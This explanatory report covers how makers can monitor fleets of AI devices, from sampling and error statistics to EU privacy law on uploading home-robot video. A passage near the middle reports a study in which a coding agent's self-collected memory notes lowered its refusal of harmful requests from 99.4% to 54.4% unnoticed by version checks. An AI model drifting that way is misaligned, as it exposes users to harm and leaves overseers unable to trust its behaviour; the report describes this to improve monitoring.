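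Another option is to compare each new clip with the clips the maker already has and upload the unusual ones. This could catch a kangaroo if the maker has few clips of kangaroos. But a clip of a man in an ordinary jacket on an ordinary drive may look like thousands of earlier ones, and the method would then miss it. Running a different model on the same camera as a check would catch some of these errors, but it would use more computing power and battery, and two models trained on similar pictures may well make the same mistake.

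An absence of uploads can therefore mean that the cameras work well or that they fail in a way no trigger covers. The maker can tell which by also collecting some clips at random. Collecting one clip in 10,000 would add about 90 gigabytes a day, less than the triggered uploads in the example. Random clips also help the maker estimate error rates across the fleet. Triggered clips contain far more problems than normal use does, so fleet estimates based on them need correcting.

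### Cost and scale in the 2026 review

Cost looks less alarming in the review by Naveed and colleagues than in NIST's workshops. Only eight of the review's sources reported the cost of monitoring as a challenge, while 14 described ways to reduce it, such as sampling heavily only when something looks wrong, judging outputs with small models instead of large ones, and replacing expensive checks with cheaper proxies. Sixteen sources reported trouble with scale, where a method that works on a small system fails under high data volumes.

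These counts are a poor guide to how large the bills are. Naveed and colleagues counted a challenge as addressed if a source dealt with at least one aspect of it. Half of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool were websites for monitoring tools, whose owners have more reason to mention savings than costs. Six of the evaluations involved more than 1,000 users, so some methods have been tested on large systems. But the review covers almost no monitoring on devices, so these savings may not apply to a million cameras.

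Nineteen sources in the review reported difficulty choosing between competing aims, such as wider coverage and lower cost. There is still no accepted method for deciding how much of a system's traffic to sample, and companies with many models lack a good way to maintain separate alarm thresholds for each one. Adding more monitors or making them more sensitive often gives people more alerts to investigate without improving the response. A maker that could afford to collect data from every camera would still have to decide which of a million cameras to investigate.

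### Will cheaper AI review remove the cost barrier?

AI has already removed most of the human work of watching footage. If the cheapest model flags 1% of the million daily hours and a person needs five minutes to check each flag, the checks take about 830 hours a day, or roughly 100 people instead of 125,000. If the maker also deletes each day's footage once the model has checked it, storage costs $9,000 a day rather than $810,000, even at the higher price.

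Review is also becoming more efficient. In September 2026, Google's *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* announced a mode in which the model chooses which parts of a video to examine instead of reading all of it at a fixed rate. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* reported that tokens per query fell from 397,600 to 47,700 in one test, and that costs fell by up to 66%. The saving may be smaller for monitoring, because a model that has to notice anything going wrong may need to examine nearly all of the footage, while one answering a specific question can skip most of it.

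Prices can also rise. Google's promotional rate for its most expensive Gemini 4 models ended on 30 November, which doubled the price from $2.00 to $4.00 per million tokens, and the introductory price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double in January 2027. The lowest cost estimates also assume one frame per second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres between two such frames, so a reviewer could miss a sudden swerve. Checking ten frames per second would multiply the cost of the pictures by ten.

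A few years of progress could easily outweigh these details. Transmission costs are harder to reduce. Even if AI review were free, a car that sent 20 gigabytes an hour would still cost $4 an hour to connect. The maker could instead run the AI reviewer inside the car as a much better trigger, but the car would then have to power a second model, and the maker would again see only what that model recognised.

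A stronger AI model can usually supply the ground truth if the answer is visible in the recording. For example, it can recognize that a clip labelled "person" shows a kangaroo. But no model can reliably predict next year's biopsy result from today's scan, and if the maker deleted the scan after a day to save on storage, it will have nothing to compare with the biopsy result when that arrives.

The maker also needs to know how good the AI reviewer is. Naveed and colleagues found little evidence on how well language models that judge other systems agree with users and experts under changing conditions. They recommend comparing the reviewer's verdicts on a selection of flagged and unflagged cases with expert opinion, or with the real outcomes once these are known. The maker would again have to wait for ground truth, but for a few thousand cases rather than for every unit.

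## Can one unit's data show that it is failing?

One unit's data can show that the unit is failing if it fails often or can test itself. The data usually can't reveal a rare harm, even if the maker collects every record and knows every correct answer, because no single unit gets enough use. In a fleet of a million healthy units, thousands will also look faulty by chance.

### What a clean record can rule out

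Suppose a garage door has an AI camera that checks whether the way is clear. The door closes ten times a day, and once in 100,000 closings it comes down on something the camera missed. The owner of one such door, which has not failed so far, wants to know whether it is as safe as the others.

If each use fails with probability p, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance, so the limit is the p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 30 uses, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives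 10%. The two get closer as n grows.

Drug companies use the rule to calculate a ceiling for the risk of a side effect that never occurred in their trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and it can make side effects that nobody observed look more common than they are. This happens when people read the ceiling as an estimate. After 100 closings without a failure, the door's ceiling is 3%, which is 3,000 times its real failure rate.

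To rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000, the owner needs 300,000 closings with no observed failure, which takes 82 years at ten a day. This assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the household notices only half of them, it takes 164 years. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

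Now suppose the camera deteriorates and the door fails ten times as often, about once in 10,000 closings. In a year of 3,650 closings the owner should expect 0.365 failures, so the chance of a year without any is e^(−0.365), or 69%, compared with 96% for a healthy door. A year without failures is therefore very weak evidence that the door is healthy.

When bad doors are rare, even a door that fails is probably healthy. If one door in 1,000 has the higher rate, fewer than 1% of the doors that fail during a year are bad, because there are so many more healthy doors.

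The fleet as a whole is much easier to judge. A fleet of 100,000 doors closes a million times a day and has about ten failures a day at the normal rate. If a software update made every door ten times as likely to fail, there would be about 100 failures the next day. A doubling of the failure rate would also show within days, since a healthy fleet has 20 or more failures on only about one day in 290. The maker has to learn of the failures for this to work, but doesn't need to know which doors failed.

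### A million tests at once

Hospital statistics show how easily a small unit can look bad by chance. In 2013, two of the 42 pneumonia patients at Ellenville Regional Hospital died, 2.31 times the expected rate. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* calculates that a hospital with the expected rate would have two or more such deaths in 21% of years by luck. An imaginary hospital with 20 deaths among 420 patients would have the same ratio, but the probability of 20 or more deaths by luck would be only 0.057%.

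If a hospital with no underlying problem would have only a 0.057% chance of doing as badly as one hospital did, that hospital's result is strong evidence of a problem. But in a fleet of a million healthy units with the same chance, about 570 would do that badly by luck.

Suppose a maker tests each of a million home cameras for a fault that 100 of them have. The test catches 90% of the faulty cameras and gives a false alarm for 1% of the healthy ones. It raises about 10,000 alarms, of which 90 are real. If an engineer needs a day to check each alarm, the maker needs more than 40 engineers for a year to find those 90 cameras, and they spend 99% of their time checking healthy ones.

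A stricter threshold would help, but it would also miss more faults. To see how many, assume the test gives each camera a score, and that the scores of healthy and faulty cameras follow two bell curves of the same width.

| False-alarm rate per healthy camera | False alarms | Faulty cameras caught, out of 100 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 70 | 6.5% |
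| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 46 | 31% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 13 | 93% |

The maker can also start by deciding what share of its alarms may be false. Statisticians call the expected share the false discovery rate. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) recommends monitoring many units with a procedure by Benjamini and Hochberg instead of a fixed threshold. For each camera, the maker calculates a p-value, the probability that a healthy camera would score at least as badly. It ranks the cameras from the lowest p-value to the highest and finds the last one whose p-value is no more than its rank times the accepted share, divided by the number of cameras. It then flags that camera and all those ranked before it. With an accepted share of 10%, this would flag about 17 cameras in the example, 15 of them faulty, and leave the other 85 faulty cameras in use.

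*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) describes limiting either the chance of even one false alarm or the expected number of false alarms. A maker might well want to avoid even one if it would trigger a recall, which is expensive and public. Hundreds of false alarms do little damage if each only leads to a message asking the owner to wipe the lens.

Retesting often works better than a stricter threshold. If the maker tests the 10,089 flagged cameras again on new data, and the second result doesn't depend on the first, about 100 healthy cameras and 81 faulty ones will still be flagged. The strict threshold that gave 100 false alarms caught only 46 faulty cameras. But a healthy camera that failed the first test because it faces a busy junction will probably fail again, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence.

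Continuous monitoring creates more chances for false alarms. A monitor that gives one false alarm per unit every ten years produces about 270 a day across a million units. A maker could limit the probability that a healthy unit ever raises a false alarm, rather than how often false alarms occur. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of methods for spotting changes in many data streams, explains that the alarm threshold must then rise over time, so a fault that begins late can take long to detect.

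### Combining a unit's record with the fleet's

If one garage door fails in its first year, its own record gives a failure rate of one in 3,650, or 27 times the fleet average. That estimate is far too high for most such doors, but the fleet average is too low for the few that are faulty. Partial pooling combines the two estimates.

The usual version assumes that the true failure rates of the units follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. It also assumes that each unit's failures follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events at a constant rate. The estimated rate for a unit with k failures in n uses is then

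(a + k) / (b + n)

The maker gets a and b from the fleet's data. The formula then treats each unit as if it had already failed a times in b uses when it started. The ratio a/b is the average failure rate, and b sets how much weight that average gets. This weight is large when the units are much alike and small when they differ a lot.

Suppose a is 2 and b is 200,000 for the garage doors. The door that failed once in its first year then has an estimated failure rate of 3/203,650, or about one in 68,000 closings, which is 1.5 times the average. A door with no failures in its first year has an estimated rate of about one in 102,000. A door's own record has as much weight as the fleet average only after 200,000 closings, which takes 55 years.

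Frequent errors give a very different result. Take a home camera with moisture behind its lens that gets ten of its 20 clips wrong each day, in a fleet with a 3% error rate, and let a be 3 and b be 100. Its estimated error rate is 11% after one day, 30% after a week and 43% after a month. (For a share of clips, statisticians replace the gamma with a beta distribution, but the formula stays the same.)

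Researchers use this kind of model in several fields. *Nonparametric Shrinkage Estimation in High Dimensional Generalized Linear Models via Polya Trees* (2019) applies it to accident claims per insurance policy, and *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities* (2026) applies it to equipment failure rates.

Without enough pooling, a few failures can badly distort a forecast. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, studied more than 500,000 hard drives owned by the storage company Backblaze. When they gave each drive model its own wear-out pattern, they forecast 4,471,820 failures for 2019, but only 2,048 occurred. Nearly all of the excess came from one Toshiba model, whose estimated wear-out curve was far too steep because it was based on eight earlier failures.

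Forecasts that pooled all drive models were also wrong, though much less so. They predicted about a third too many failures, because failure-prone models from the early years dominated the average. A maker with several hardware versions should therefore compare each camera with others of the same version first.

Pooling can also hide a failing unit. If nearly all units are alike and a handful are terrible, a single gamma curve describes the fleet badly and pulls the estimates for the terrible ones too far towards the average. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) describes a mixture of two gamma curves, which drug-safety analysts often use. One curve can cover the ordinary cases and the other the extreme ones.

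### Faults that one unit's data do reveal

The camera with the wet lens is easy to find if the maker can learn that its labels were wrong, for example from the owner's corrections. A healthy camera with a 3% error rate would get ten or more of its 20 daily clips wrong about once in 12 billion days, so an alarm set at ten errors a day would almost never go off for a healthy camera, even in a fleet of a million.

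Some units give warning before they fail. Hard drives record their own condition, including the number of damaged sectors. Amer and Long counted a drive as flagged from the first day any of five such readings was above zero. Flagged drives failed at 16.3% a year and the others at 0.4%. The flagged drives accounted for 7.4% of operating time but 76% of failures, and most of the drives that failed had been flagged for over a month.

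These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Backblaze removes drives partly on the basis of these same readings and records the removals as failures. Many warnings also come too late for planning. Only 39% of a year's failures were in drives that already had a warning on 1 January. Even so, a few readings from each drive give a good idea of which drives to check. An AI camera could report its chip temperature, restarts and picture sharpness in the same way.

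Self-tests can reveal more because the unit works on a problem with a known answer. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimated that about one in every 1,000 chips at Google has a manufacturing defect that produces wrong results without any error message. These chips err repeatedly, and in tests the median known bad processor gave one wrong output in about 1,200 hours. By the rule of three, five months of testing without an error would rule out a rate that high, compared with 82 years for the garage door.

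On one of Google's server platforms, suspicious signs in the machines' health records revealed 49% of the defective machines. Tests run after the machines had gone into service found 29%, tests before use found 12%, and checks built into important software found the rest. A suspected fault can be hard to confirm. When Google sent selected chips back to the manufacturers for analysis, the manufacturers found nothing wrong with 36% of them.

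A home camera could run 1,000 stored clips every night and compare its labels with the factory's. This would reveal a damaged chip or a corrupted model file, but not a wet lens, because stored clips don't pass through the lens.

A signal too noisy to judge one unit may still be useful across many. *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) presents a system in which each phone flags an image when its model is less than 90% confident of the answer. These flags are often wrong. The phone sends each flag to a server, along with details such as location and weather, and the server looks for details that occur unusually often with flags. In the paper's example, a phone in New York raises a false flag on a clear day, but phones in both New York and Helsinki raise flags in snow, so snow is the likely cause. The system then adapts the model to snow. On street photographs with artificial bad weather,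 adapting models in this way raised accuracy by 15% on average.

### When each unit learns separately

Everything so far assumes that a unit stays the same and resembles the others. On-device adaptation undermines both assumptions. Suppose 2,000 hospital scanners keep learning after sale, and half reach 98% accuracy while the other half fall to 82%. The fleet's average accuracy would be 90%, even though no scanner performs at that level.

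A unit's history also becomes less useful whenever its model changes. If the garage door's camera updated itself every week, each version would record at most 70 closings. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 4% on that version's failure rate, however many years the door had worked safely.

A model's accuracy can vary widely between conditions. After Hao and colleagues adapted an image model to fog, it got 67% of foggy images right but only 16% of images with other kinds of disturbance. It got 27% of clear images right, compared with 75% for a model adapted to clear images.

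Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Motley*, found that personalising a shared model by training it further on each device's data gave the best average accuracy on three of four datasets. Some devices can become less accurate even when the average improves. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019) compared accuracy before and after personalisation for tens of thousands of users. With the best of three settings, 47% gained at least two percentage points, and the rest gained less or lost accuracy.

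It may be impossible to tell from a device's own data that personalisation has made it less accurate. In *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* (2022), personalisation always improved accuracy on the data that the device had learned from, but some devices became less accurate on new data. Whether a given device improved or got worse could depend on the random numbers used in training. A maker that checked each unit only on its training data would therefore see improvement in all of them.

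Devices with little data seem to be most at risk. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) examined the worst-off device in a group that trains a model together. When the smallest device had about 20 examples, personalisation removed nearly all of the shared model's protection. A rarely used scanner in a rural clinic could be in that position, and it would also produce the least evidence of its own decline.

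Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, argue that privacy protection makes such declines harder to find. In federated learning, devices train a model on their own data and send only the changes to a server, which averages them. The server doesn't see any device's outputs, so it can't measure how well each model follows safety rules. Oh and Bui suggest measuring the spread of performance across devices as well as the average. They base their argument on reasoning and a review of twelve benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often real fleets fail in this way.

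An AI product's behaviour can change even when its model doesn't. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let an AI coding agent collect notes on strategies from its earlier tasks, without changing its model. With these notes, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. A maker that checked only the model's version number would have missed this. A household robot with a memory could plausibly change similarly.

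One way to check for failure is to give every unit the same test at regular intervals. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained three small language models on three tasks in turn. After each task, they ran the models on a fixed set of questions that was never part of the training and measured how far each model's next-word probabilities had moved from the original model's. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / old probability), weighted by the new probabilities, and is zero if nothing has changed. In some cases it detected harmful changes that did not show in the task scores alone.

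This method could work without a connection to the maker. The learned changes are stored in a small add-on to the model, so a unit can switch the add-on off and compare the original model's answers with its current ones. But a large change may be harmless, or even the purpose of the learning. The maker still has to decide how much change is too much, and the exam can only detect changes in the answers to its own questions.

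*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting a rise in the error rate itself, without correct answers from the field. Before deployment, the method uses 1,000 labelled examples to learn how the model's uncertainty relates to its errors. During use, it converts the uncertainty into a cautious lower bound on the average error rate so far, and raises an alarm if that bound exceeds the original error rate by more than a set margin, such as five percentage points. In tests, it raised an alarm within 25 batches on badly distorted images and raised none on undistorted images. It also detected a model that had begun giving every image the same label.

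The method depends on the link between uncertainty and errors, which must hold as the model changes. It mostly held in the tests, but checking it requires the correct answers that the method is meant to do without. The bound covers the average error rate since monitoring began, so a later failure takes longer to detect. If a camera's error rate jumped to 50% after a year at 3%, the average would take more than six weeks to rise by five percentage points, unless the maker had restarted the average.

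For a fleet, the bigger problem is false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues set the probability of a false alarm at no more than 20% per model, which is tolerable for a company that watches a single model. The same limit would allow up to 200,000 false alarms across a million cameras that each learn separately. A stricter limit would reduce that number, but each camera would need more data and more time before it could raise a real alarm.

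## What data may a maker collect from products people own?

In the European Union, the maker of a home robot generally needs the owner's consent before it uploads video to check the robot's errors, and it may keep only what the check requires. The AI Act's monitoring duty doesn't change this. In the United States, makers have much more freedom as long as they don't mislead customers about what they collect.

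Suppose a company has sold 500,000 floor-cleaning robots to European households. Each has a camera and an AI model that recognises cables, socks and pets so that the robot can steer around them. The company wants to upload ten-second clips so that reviewers can check whether the model was right. Under EU law, the ePrivacy Directive covers taking information from the device, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers whatever the company does with information about people, and the Data Act covers its use of information that isn't about anyone.

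### Getting the clip off the robot

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, requires a user's informed consent for storing any information in their "terminal equipment" or gaining access to information already stored there, according to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice*. A connected car is terminal equipment, according to Fox Rothschild's *European Data Protection Board Issues Final Connected Vehicles Guidelines* (2021), and a robot on the home Wi-Fi almost certainly is too. In the 2019 Planet49 case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the information doesn't have to be personal for the rule to apply, and that a pre-ticked box is not consent.

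The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In its guidelines on the scope of Article 5(3), the EDPB (2024) treats it as access when a company's software instructs a device to send information back. Under this reading, the company accesses the clip even if the robot sends it automatically. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warns that such a wide reading may have unintended consequences. One is that an error count, which the robot calculates itself and sends once a day, needs the same consent as a video of the bedroom. A warning that the robot shows only to its owner is less likely to need consent, because the maker receives nothing.

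JD Supra, a legal news site, summarises the two exceptions. One covers access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication. The other covers access that is "strictly necessary" to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

Routine safety monitoring probably needs consent, because a robot can clean the floor without uploading anything. European regulators have long judged whether data collection is strictly necessary by what the user asked for rather than by what helps the provider. On this basis, they refused in 2012 to exempt website analytics from the consent requirement, and analytics has much in common with checking errors across a fleet. One could argue that safety monitoring is strictly necessary too, since buyers want a robot that avoids their pets and the company can't improve it without seeing its mistakes.

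An exception applies when the owner asks for help. If the robot keeps getting stuck and the owner presses "send this to support", the upload is part of a service the owner requested. The same is true of a subscription in which a human operator looks through a stuck robot's camera to free it. In both cases, the exception covers only the footage needed for that request, not clips from other days.

Where consent is necessary, the owner must be free to refuse it and able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A company that disables a robot when its owner refuses would have trouble showing that any owner consented freely.

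### Reviewing and keeping the clip

The GDPR applies if the clip is personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. It usually is, even if it shows only a carpet, because the company can link it to the owner's account through the robot's serial number. In its guidelines on connected vehicles, the EDPB considers even technical data about a car to concern its driver or passengers. By the same reasoning, a record of how often a robot's wheels jam is information about the household.

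Replacing the serial number with a code changes little if the company keeps the key. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal for one organisation but not for another. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the data remain personal for the company in charge and its processors, the contractors that handle data on its behalf. They may not be personal for an independent recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. A firm that the robot's maker hires to label clips would normally be a processor, so the GDPR would still apply to its work.

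The company also needs one of the GDPR's six lawful bases for using the clip. Contractual necessity is a poor fit, because the EDPB doesn't generally accept that improving a service is necessary to provide it. Legitimate interest is more plausible. The company would have to show that it has a genuine interest, that it needs the clips to pursue it, and that the rights of the people filmed don't outweigh it. But since the upload already requires consent, the EDPB expects consent to be the basis for later processing in many cases too, as Fox Rothschild notes. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, objected to the draft guidelines on cars in its *Response to EDPB draft Guidelines on connected vehicles and mobility-related applications* (2020), arguing that they left companies with only consent and contract as bases. The Future of Privacy Forum read the same draft less strictly in *EDPB Draft Guidelines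 on Connected Cars Focus on Data Protection by Design* and concluded that some later uses would not need consent.

The basis a company chooses for collecting data limits how it can use that data later. If an owner agreed to error checks, the company can't rely on that agreement to build advertising profiles. Under the board's guidelines on cars, for example, a carmaker that collects telemetry for maintenance may not pass it to insurers for driver profiles without the driver's consent.

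Whatever the basis, the data must be limited to what the purpose requires. To estimate an error rate, the company might need 10,000 random ten-second clips, or 28 hours of video. If every robot runs for an hour a day, the fleet records 500,000 hours daily, so the company can hardly claim to need all of it. It should also remove the sound if reviewers don't use it, and process as much of the data as possible on the robot.

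The GDPR sets no fixed storage period. Reviewers might need a few weeks to check a routine clip, while engineers might need a clip of an unexplained failure until they have fixed the fault and tested the repair. The closest official example is a case study on accident research with volunteers' cars in the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021). The board considers it reasonable to keep technical data for five years after the study ends. A maker could use this to justify a long period for a defined investigation, but not for an archive of everyday cleaning.

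### Guests, children and pill bottles

An owner's consent to uploading footage doesn't cover guests. The EDPB (2021) makes a similar point about cars, whose cameras may record passengers and people walking past. For guests, the company would have to rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis. Few guests expect a stranger to review footage of their visit, and a floor robot's camera is low enough to film a crawling baby. The company's case is stronger if it keeps the clips short, blurs faces and deletes everything within weeks.

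The robot could also discard every clip that contains a person, but it would have to rely on its own model to detect people. If the model mistook a person for a chair, the robot would still upload the clip. That clip would also be among the most useful for safety, because a robot that doesn't recognise people may run into them.

The GDPR exempts people who film for purely household purposes, but not a company that uses their footage. In February 2023, the Dutch data protection authority announced that Tesla had changed its "Sentry Mode" to film bystanders less, following an investigation. Parked cars had been continuously filming everyone who came near. The authority held car owners legally responsible for these recordings, but a robot maker that uploaded clips for its own checks would itself be responsible.

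The GDPR gives health data stronger protection, prohibiting their use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A clip might show a pill bottle on the floor or a hospital bed in the living room. The EDPB's guidelines on video devices suggest that footage of a person in a wheelchair isn't automatically health data, and that it matters whether somebody uses it to infer something about health. But in a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects mixed data in bulk and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A careful maker would therefore ask for explicit consent and tell reviewers to delete clips that hint at a person's health.

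### When the data are not personal

If a logistics company owns 40 robots that clean an empty warehouse at night, their motor temperatures and error counts reveal little about any individual and are probably not personal data. Before the Data Act, makers often treated such data as their own. Since 12 September 2025, Article 4(13) of the Act has allowed a maker to use non-personal data from a connected product only under a contract with the user, meaning the person or business that owns, rents or leases the product.

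The contract can be part of the terms of sale. It should state how the maker will use the data, and improving the product is an acceptable purpose. The maker may not use the data to work out the user's financial situation or production methods in a way that could harm the user's business, and it may share the data with others only as far as the contract with the user requires. Before the sale, the seller must state what kind of data the product generates, roughly how much, and whether it does so continuously. Users can request the data, so the logistics company could check the maker's claims about error rates itself.

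A contract with the first buyer doesn't bind the second, so if the logistics company sells its robots, the maker needs an agreement with the new owner, but may not know who that is. The maker could ask for one when the new owner sets up the robot's app, but if the robot works without the app, the new owner might never agree to a contract.

The Data Act does not replace the other laws. A contract about motor temperatures doesn't satisfy Article 5(3), which also covers non-personal information. If the data are personal, the GDPR takes precedence. The line between personal and non-personal data isn't always clear, and a single cleaner on the night shift could make the warehouse robots' logs personal. The *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade association, asks lawmakers to resolve conflicts between the Data Act and the GDPR.

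### Does a duty to monitor justify the collection?

One lawful basis for collecting data under the GDPR is that the company needs it to meet a legal obligation. The floor robot's maker probably can't use this basis, because the AI Act's monitoring duty (Article 72) applies only to "high-risk" systems and the robot is unlikely to be one.

Even the maker of a high-risk product couldn't rely on Article 72 alone to collect personal data. The AI Act doesn't change the GDPR or the ePrivacy Directive, and under recital 63 it is not a legal ground for using personal data unless it specifically provides for one. Article 72 requires makers to collect "relevant data" but doesn't list any. A maker could still argue that it needs some personal data to fulfil this duty, and a regulator might agree for a narrow set of records. The argument would be weak for continuous video, and it wouldn't remove the need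 for consent to the upload.

Lawmakers can create a clear legal basis for collecting data. Since 2018, new car models in the EU have had to call the emergency services automatically after a serious crash and send a short, fixed set of data that includes the car's position. The carmaker doesn't have to argue about which data is necessary, because legislators have already decided. The EDPB's guidelines on cars include a case study of this system, called eCall.

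Without such a list, the maker has to reconcile a duty to collect enough data with a duty to collect no more than it needs. These duties conflict less often than one might expect, because a maker can discover, count and explain failures without data from most of its units. Collecting from fewer units is then both lawful and sufficient, although owners who refuse consent may differ from those who agree. The conflict is sharpest for a maker that wants to judge every unit by its raw video.

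Data minimisation also makes it harder to investigate failures that nobody anticipated. Suppose owners report in November that their robots have been knocking over candles. The company would like to search the spring's clips to see how often robots came close to one, but it deleted them in May, when the error check was complete. It couldn't have kept everything just in case, because "we might need it one day" is not a specific purpose under the GDPR. It can only start collecting new clips and wait. Some safety knowledge is therefore lost, and the loss is greatest for rare failures.

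### Sensitive data for bias checks

A robot might recognise people less reliably if they have dark skin or use a wheelchair. To find out, the company has to compare error rates between groups, which means recording people's ethnicity or disability. The GDPR treats both as sensitive data, at least where the record of a disability reveals something about health.

An exception in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act allowed makers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The maker had to show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It also had to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it had corrected the bias or the storage period ended. The 2026 amendment moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it, under conditions, to systems that are not high-risk,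 so the robot's maker may be able to use it too.

The exception lifts the ban on using sensitive data, but it doesn't give the company the right to take that data from a robot. The owner must still consent to the upload, and someone has to find out which groups the people in the clips belong to. Having reviewers guess ethnicity from video would be intrusive and unreliable. It would be simpler to recruit a few hundred volunteers from different groups, ask for their explicit consent, and test the robot with them.

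### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that amended the AI Act. It would change the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules and the Data Act, but it isn't law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Negotiations can't begin until then, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) confirmed in late November.

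| Matter | Law in December 2026 | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Taking data from a device | Consent, with two exceptions | Consent, with more exceptions, including audience measurement and device security |
| Using personal data for AI | Legitimate interest possible, case by case | A GDPR article stating that AI can be a legitimate interest |
| Sensitive data in AI development and operation | No general exception | A limited exception with safeguards |
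| Coded data | Personal for those who can identify the people | Same definition, with a new article to explain it |

The new exceptions to consent would probably not cover the robot's clips. In a May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the security exception covered security updates that don't change how the software works. Checking whether a robot recognises a cat also serves a different purpose from protecting it from hackers. The exception for audience measurement came closer, since it covered anonymous totals that a provider compiles for its own use. But it was about the use of online services, and a robot's error count would not fit that purpose well.

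The Commission proposed the article on AI as Article 88c. In April, Agence Europe (2026) reported that member states opposed it, although the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, had been willing to accept it with safeguards. By September it was back in the text. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quoted Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb, who called the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and the promised safeguards a "decoration". The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that the Council approved the article in October as Article 88bis, with a reference to people's right to object.

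This article would help the robot's maker mainly after the upload. The maker would still need consent to take the clip, because the Council wants to keep the ePrivacy rules as a separate law. *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by the Hungarian trade association IVSZ, warned that the article could become inoperative if consent requirements in other laws took precedence over it. The maker might, however, try to rely on the article to train its next model on clips it already has. Schrems objects to this kind of reuse, in which data that people handed over for one purpose become available for another.

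DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) goes further, proposing to move all data from devices under the GDPR's lawful bases. A maker could then rely on legitimate interest for the upload itself and let owners opt out. The software industry group BSA and other associations complained in May that the Council's exceptions to consent were extremely narrow. The digital rights network EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls for rejecting the whole package. The EU's data protection bodies support simplification but raise "key concerns" in EDPB and EDPS's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

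Industry has a good case for collecting simple counts unless the owner opts out. A daily message that the robot made four errors does very little harm, and the maker would get data from many more homes than if owners had to opt in. The case is much weaker for video from inside a home, where a mistake by the company can do serious damage.

### Three cases of misuse

Footage from home robots has leaked. In *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* (2022), Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review described 15 pictures that robot vacuums had taken in people's homes in 2020. The maker, iRobot, had sent the footage to Scale AI, a company that hires people to label data for AI training. Workers in Venezuela then posted pictures in closed online groups. iRobot confirmed its robots had taken them, but said these were modified test models whose users were employees or paid volunteers who had agreed in writing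 to send video.

The leak therefore happened despite consent, though in a January 2023 follow-up several testers told Guo they felt misled about who would see their homes. iRobot said it was ending its relationship with the contractor responsible. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy under a plan to hand ownership to its Chinese manufacturer, Picea. People who share video with a maker can't be sure who will own the company five years later.

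Reuters reported in April 2023, in *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*, that groups of Tesla employees had shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One video showed a naked man approaching a car, and another showed a car hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla had told customers that camera recordings remained anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made. A Tesla owner filed a proposed class action in California the day after the report. Reuters relied on former employees and couldn't establish whether the sharing had continued.

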